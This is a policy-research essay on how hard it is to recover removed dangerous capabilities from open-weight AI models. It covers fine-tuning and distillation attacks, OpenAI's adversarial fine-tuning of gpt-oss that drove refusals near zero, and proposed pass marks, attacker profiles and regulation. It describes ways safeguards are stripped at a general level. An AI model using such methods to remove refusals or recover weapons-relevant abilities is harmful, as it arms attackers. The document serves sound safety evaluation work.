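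The effort needed to train a new model limits what any safeguard can achieve. Henderson and colleagues aim to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an attacker "would rather start from scratch", and protection beyond that point makes no difference. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning its protected models for a forbidden task took about as much effort as starting again, or more. The tests covered classifiers and generative models, and a small classifier may take little effort to train from scratch.

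An attacker has at least three ways to avoid a protected model's safeguards:

- Train a new model from scratch, with the dangerous subject included.
- Train an unprotected network to copy the released model's outputs, then teach it the missing subject.
- Start from another open-weight model that lacks the safeguard.

The cheapest of these alternatives limits how much a defence can raise an attacker's costs. According to Sakamoto and colleagues, copying a model from its outputs costs roughly as much as pretraining one, and no defence can withstand an attacker who can afford either. Using another open-weight model could cost far less. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue that restricting access achieves little if an equally capable model is freely available.

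The ceiling is lower than it first appears, but most current safeguards fail long before they reach it unless a suitable alternative model is available. The test is therefore still worth running, although the ceiling limits how much assurance a pass could give.

### People want to change models

Waste glass only has to stay unchanged, but Henderson and colleagues call the ability to adapt to many tasks from a few examples a defining capability of large pretrained models. Attackers rely on the same ability, so making a model as inert as glass would remove much of its value.

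The Apple study illustrates this trade-off. A computer running a model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. During training, it has to keep or recalculate them to work out how to change the weights. Sakamoto and colleagues replaced one component in every layer with a chain of more than 140 small steps that produces nearly the same output. Training then takes much more memory or computation, but running the model need not take much more of either. With the team's own optimised software, a version of the method made an 8-billion-parameter model take 22% longer to process very long inputs.

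The researchers tested resistance to fine-tuning on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The protected model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the original needed to match it, and a third more computation per token, so it needed at least 6.4 times as much computation overall. It never matched the original's best result. With unoptimised software, it took 109 times as much chip time, but the researchers say this overstates what an attacker would face.

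The defence applies to every subject, so an attacker can't avoid it by choosing different data. But harmless users pay the same extra cost, and the defence itself lowered the model's score on the MMLU general exam from 40.3% to 36.8% before any fine-tuning. A roughly sixfold increase is also modest when the original attack is cheap. It would raise the cost of a $50 attack to about $320, which might inconvenience a hobbyist with many projects more than an attacker with one.

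Still, some people who download a model don't want to retrain it, and Sakamoto and colleagues' defence lets them run the model privately or inspect it. A model that resists all fine-tuning could be a reasonable product for them.

Developers might also be able to block only some kinds of adaptation. Henderson and colleagues trained a small language model to resist learning to identify people's gender from text, while leaving it able to learn to classify their professions. This is some evidence that selective blocking is possible, but the experiment was small and covered two narrow tasks. Blocking a whole field of science without affecting neighbouring fields is much harder.

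*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes restricting fine-tuning by user instead of by subject. The developer concentrates most of the pretraining in a small part of the network and tells only authorised users which weights belong to it. Anyone else has to change all the weights, which makes training unstable. Approved customers could still fine-tune the model, but the developer would have to decide whom to trust, and one customer could leak the information to everyone else.

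### Dangerous knowledge is also useful

A vitrification plant can treat a whole tank of waste because nobody needs the contents. A model developer has to separate dangerous knowledge from medicine, biology and computer security, where much of that knowledge is also useful. To write secure software, for example, a programmer needs to know how attackers break into insecure software.

Removing dangerous knowledge can make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new situations. They consider unlearning better suited to deleting specific personal data, which the developer can identify, than to controlling broad capabilities.

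Reasoning makes the separation harder. For example, grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut, and the same enzyme breaks down simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. A model that knows both facts can work out that the juice raises blood levels of the drug, even if the developer has removed every statement of that conclusion. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of the two facts, weaken the model's reasoning, or train it to avoid this inference. Removing a fact affects the model's answers to other questions that depend on it, weakening its reasoning affects almost everything it does, and a little fine-tuning might undo the training against the inference.

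The overlap is less of a problem for specialised subjects. Most people who use a general assistant never need advanced virology, and a developer could keep a fuller version of the model for approved laboratories. Experiments on filtering out whole subjects have found fairly small effects on unrelated abilities. Nuclear material can also be useful. The United States once planned to bury plutonium that it is now offering to companies as reactor fuel.

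This difference weakens the comparison least because testers can still measure how hard it is to recover a subject and how much damage removing it does, whatever other uses the subject has. Those other uses do limit how much developers are willing to remove, which may be very little in computer security.

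## What pass mark would make sense, and who could apply it?

A sensible pass mark would have two parts. Recovering a dangerous capability from the new weights should be no easier than getting it elsewhere, and no model should pass if an attacker with a stated budget can raise it above a fixed level of danger. Without the fixed level, the amount of danger allowed could rise with every release. Several organisations could help apply the pass mark, but much of their testing so far has been on closed models.

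### A relative mark for weights

Both nuclear standards are comparisons. Waste glass has to outperform the EA glass, which is a fixed benchmark, and surplus plutonium has to be about as hard to obtain and use as the plutonium in spent fuel, which is a hazard that already exists. The decision to release a model is closer to the plutonium case, because the concern is how much the release adds to what a dangerous person can already get.

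For a given attacker, the mark could be written as:

**C(new model, L) ≥ min[C(existing models, L), C(published sources, L)]**

Here L is a level of dangerous ability, and C is the least the attacker would have to spend to reach L from each starting point.

Suppose the company that wants to publish a model without medical knowledge sets L at 80% on a medical exam. Its testers need $20,000 to fine-tune the model to that score. They can get the same score from another open-weight model by spending $500 to remove its refusals. The company's model passes, because anyone who wants medical answers would start with the other model.

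The result can change at a higher level. Suppose the other model never gets above 80%, however long the testers train it, while the company's model reaches 90% for $25,000 because it reasons better. If reaching 90% without either model would take $1 million of expert help, the company's model fails. Testers therefore need to check levels beyond what existing models can reach, because a strong new model is most likely to add capability there.

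The figures on both sides of the comparison are only upper limits, as is any measurement of how hard recovery is. Testers can make the comparison fairer by attacking every model with equal effort, but an attack they haven't tried could still work on the new model alone.

### The argument over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds very little if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed the best closed ones, and use a simplified evaluation for models well behind them. Developers then don't have to damage a useful model to remove something that attackers can download elsewhere. The National Academy of Sciences used the same reasoning to set the upper limit of its spent-fuel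 standard.

The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that testers need a shared account of what people could do without the model, which is often hard to establish. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

Published sources are a particularly awkward baseline, because information can be public and still be hard to find or understand. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices answered questions about biosecurity. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. A developer therefore can't show that a capability adds nothing just by pointing to a textbook. The developer has to compare what a person can achieve using the model with what the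 same person could achieve using the textbook.

Closed models can also be a misleading baseline, because their developers can close an attacker's account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, although closed image generators also exist.

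The marginal-risk argument is sound when attackers can already use the alternative on the same terms. It therefore usually requires comparing a new open-weight model with other open-weight models, after attacking all of them.

### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI came close to applying a mark of this kind in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. "High" is a danger level in OpenAI's own framework, and in biology it means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

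Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while keeping its general abilities. They then trained one version to do biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

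They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the answers an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests, against o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
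| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down, against Kimi K2 | About the same |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, against DeepSeek R1 | Slightly better |
| Long written answers on biological threats, against all three open-weight models | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols, against the open-weight models | Clearly better, even before the fine-tuning |
| Four outside biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
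| Hacking challenges and simulated networks, against o3 | No better on any test; every model scored zero on the networks without hints |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI then published the weights.

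Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little training data and used simple software around the model, so a better attack might have made gpt-oss more capable. They also acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, which underestimates what attackers could already do and exaggerates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. This uneven comparison makes the relative finding more reassuring, but it does not support the claim that gpt-oss stayed below High, which depends on how good the attack was.

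The study is also weak evidence of how hard a removed capability is to recover. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. There was therefore little lost ability to recover, and the researchers did not try putting the filtered documents back. They also measured what one large budget could achieve, not how large a budget recovery would need.

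OpenAI also chose the attack, the comparison models and most of the tests, and had an interest in the result. SecureBio's involvement helps with only part of the biology testing. Even so, the study was much better evidence for a release decision than the usual measurement of how often the unmodified model refuses.

No developer appears to have published an equivalent study for an open-weight model released in 2026. Z.AI came nearest with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Reflection AI released Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, in October. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that the company included tools for measuring how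 customisation changes the model's abilities and safeguards. These could help a customer notice accidental damage, but anything the customer learns about the original weights comes too late to affect the release.

### When the baseline keeps rising

Under a purely relative pass mark, a series of small increases in dangerous ability can add up to one that nobody would have approved as a single step. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts expect serious harm at 70. If each release may exceed the best existing model by up to 3 points, the seventh can score 71, even though each developer added little.

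Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release. The relative mark also gives the least careful developer too much influence, because one reckless release lowers the standard for everyone else.

The baseline is already rising quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the assessment's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks.

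By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Open-weight models lag closed ones by several months, so some have probably passed the same point since. This casts doubt, for biology, on Proud and Fram's claim in November 2026 that open-weight models had not yet reached the level at which removing capabilities from weights becomes critical. OpenAI's decision may have been precautionary, but ChatGPT Agent can't have been far below the High threshold.

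Fixing the list of comparison models at a particular date would stop the baseline from rising. The EA glass works this way, since its composition does not change when somebody makes a worse glass. But a fixed list eventually becomes unrealistic. Once many models exceed the baseline, blocking one more loses that model's benefits and barely slows an attacker.

A relative mark with an absolute ceiling is a reasonable compromise. Below the ceiling, a developer would only have to show that its model adds little to the risk from existing models. Above it, a model could not pass just because similar ones exist, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether to make an exception. Setting the ceiling is the hard part, because it requires a judgement about how much harm society can absorb.

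### Which attacker should the mark cover?

Recovery that is easy for a government may be impossible for a novice, so a single measure of difficulty is not enough. The table rates each barrier against three attackers, as the Academy's panel did for plutonium. It covers a large open-weight model whose developer has filtered out a dangerous subject, and assumes that most of the missing knowledge is published. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not measurements, of how much each barrier would hinder each attacker.

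| Barrier | State | Organised group | Lone novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting suitable data | Low | Moderate | High |
| Paying for computation | Zero | Low to moderate | High |
| Skill in training models | Zero to low | Moderate | High |
| Time needed | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Risk of detection during recovery | Zero to low | Low | Low |

A state could probably train its own model, so safeguards in somebody else's weights make little difference to it. They matter more to the other two attackers, the organised group and the novice. The novice's column understates the risk, because if an organised group recovers the capability and publishes the result, the novice no longer needs the data or the training skill. Running a very large model still takes expensive hardware, but the novice could rent it. The pass mark should therefore be set against an organised group, even when the main fear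 is what a lone novice would do.

Detection is a much weaker barrier here than for plutonium. Thieves have to get a heavy, radioactive object past guards, while someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on private machines may alert nobody. Using the capability can be easier to detect. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed while searching public code for flaws, but might well attract attention on a live network.

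The skill barrier is likely to shrink first. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that expertise in fine-tuning is a fragile obstacle because AI companies are trying to build systems that automate AI research. An attacker could ask one model to remove another's safeguards. Testers should give their imagined novice the best AI assistant available, or the rating will soon be out of date.

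Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results. It would also let outsiders tell whether two developers had tested against the same threat.

### One argument in a safety case

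A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A result on tamper resistance could support one part of such a case. For an open-weight release, the case might look like this:

| Argument | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An organised group cannot raise the model to a dangerous level within a stated budget | Fine-tuning attacks before release | A better attack |
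| Recovery costs more than using an existing model | The same attacks on both models | A cheap attack that works only on the new model |
| Attackers would still lack something they need, such as laboratory skill | Trials with novices | Tools that replace the missing skill |
| Society could limit the harm | Screening of DNA orders, fast repair of software flaws | Gaps in those defences |

The top two arguments rely on the same attacks, so one new method could defeat both. If each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong could be close to 20%, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated. Evidence about laboratory skill or DNA screening would add more protection than another test of the weights, because a new fine-tuning method would not affect it.

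The developer of a closed model can use more protections than the developer of an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring among them. Most of these stop working once other people have the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models, and that developers should report this greater uncertainty.

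The case for releasing a model's weights also has to remain convincing for years, because nobody can withdraw the model if the argument fails. It should state how quickly the developer expects recovering dangerous capabilities to get cheaper, and what defences hospitals or software companies need to have ready before that happens.

### Who could write the rules and run the tests?

The specification has to state which capabilities matter, how much danger is acceptable and which attackers to assume. These are public decisions about risk, so a government body should make them with advice from developers and outside experts. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has agreements with the major AI laboratories for testing before deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism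 Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. An international standards organisation could then publish the test procedure, as ASTM did for waste glass.

Government institutes could also organise trials between laboratories. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the institute's tests of filtering as a safeguard for protein models. An institute that runs such tests has the skills to prepare shared models and compare teams' attacks. Independent groups could take part too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors that began work with the company in November 2026.

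The dangerous questions should stay with a few trusted organisations, which could publish scores without the questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that this arrangement can work for a closed model. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested several versions, including one without biological safeguards, and found that an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

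An open-weight developer would need the same kind of check, with fine-tuning attacks added and enough time to act on the results. Eighteen days might be enough to redo refusal training, but a failure in data filtering could require retraining the model. Outside testing should therefore start on smaller trial models, well before the final model is ready.

### What do current rules require?

Governments have mostly required transparency. Zhang notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, while the EU's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. He says governments have generally not prescribed specific technical measures against biological or cyber misuse. A developer can therefore disclose its methods without having to meet a common pass mark for tamper resistance.

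A US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review before release and a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that this process will also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Classification keeps dangerous test material away from attackers, but it makes the results hard for outside laboratories to reproduce. Publishing the procedure with harmless stand-in questions would let outsiders check at least the method.

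Company frameworks typically commit a developer to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold. Zhang examined the policies of 12 frontier developers as of April 2026 and found that they described attackers very differently. Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published such descriptions.

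The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is more specific to open weights, calling for capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning and sorting models into three zones. Developers can release a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must withhold a red one until a new evaluation. The thresholds depend on an overall judgement about the model's abilities, the likely attackers, the setting in which people use it and society's defences. Like the Academy's panel, Tse and colleagues prefer this to a separate test for each factor. They also expect developers with different risk tolerances to reach different conclusions about the same model, so two companies could get identical attack results but only one might publish the weights.
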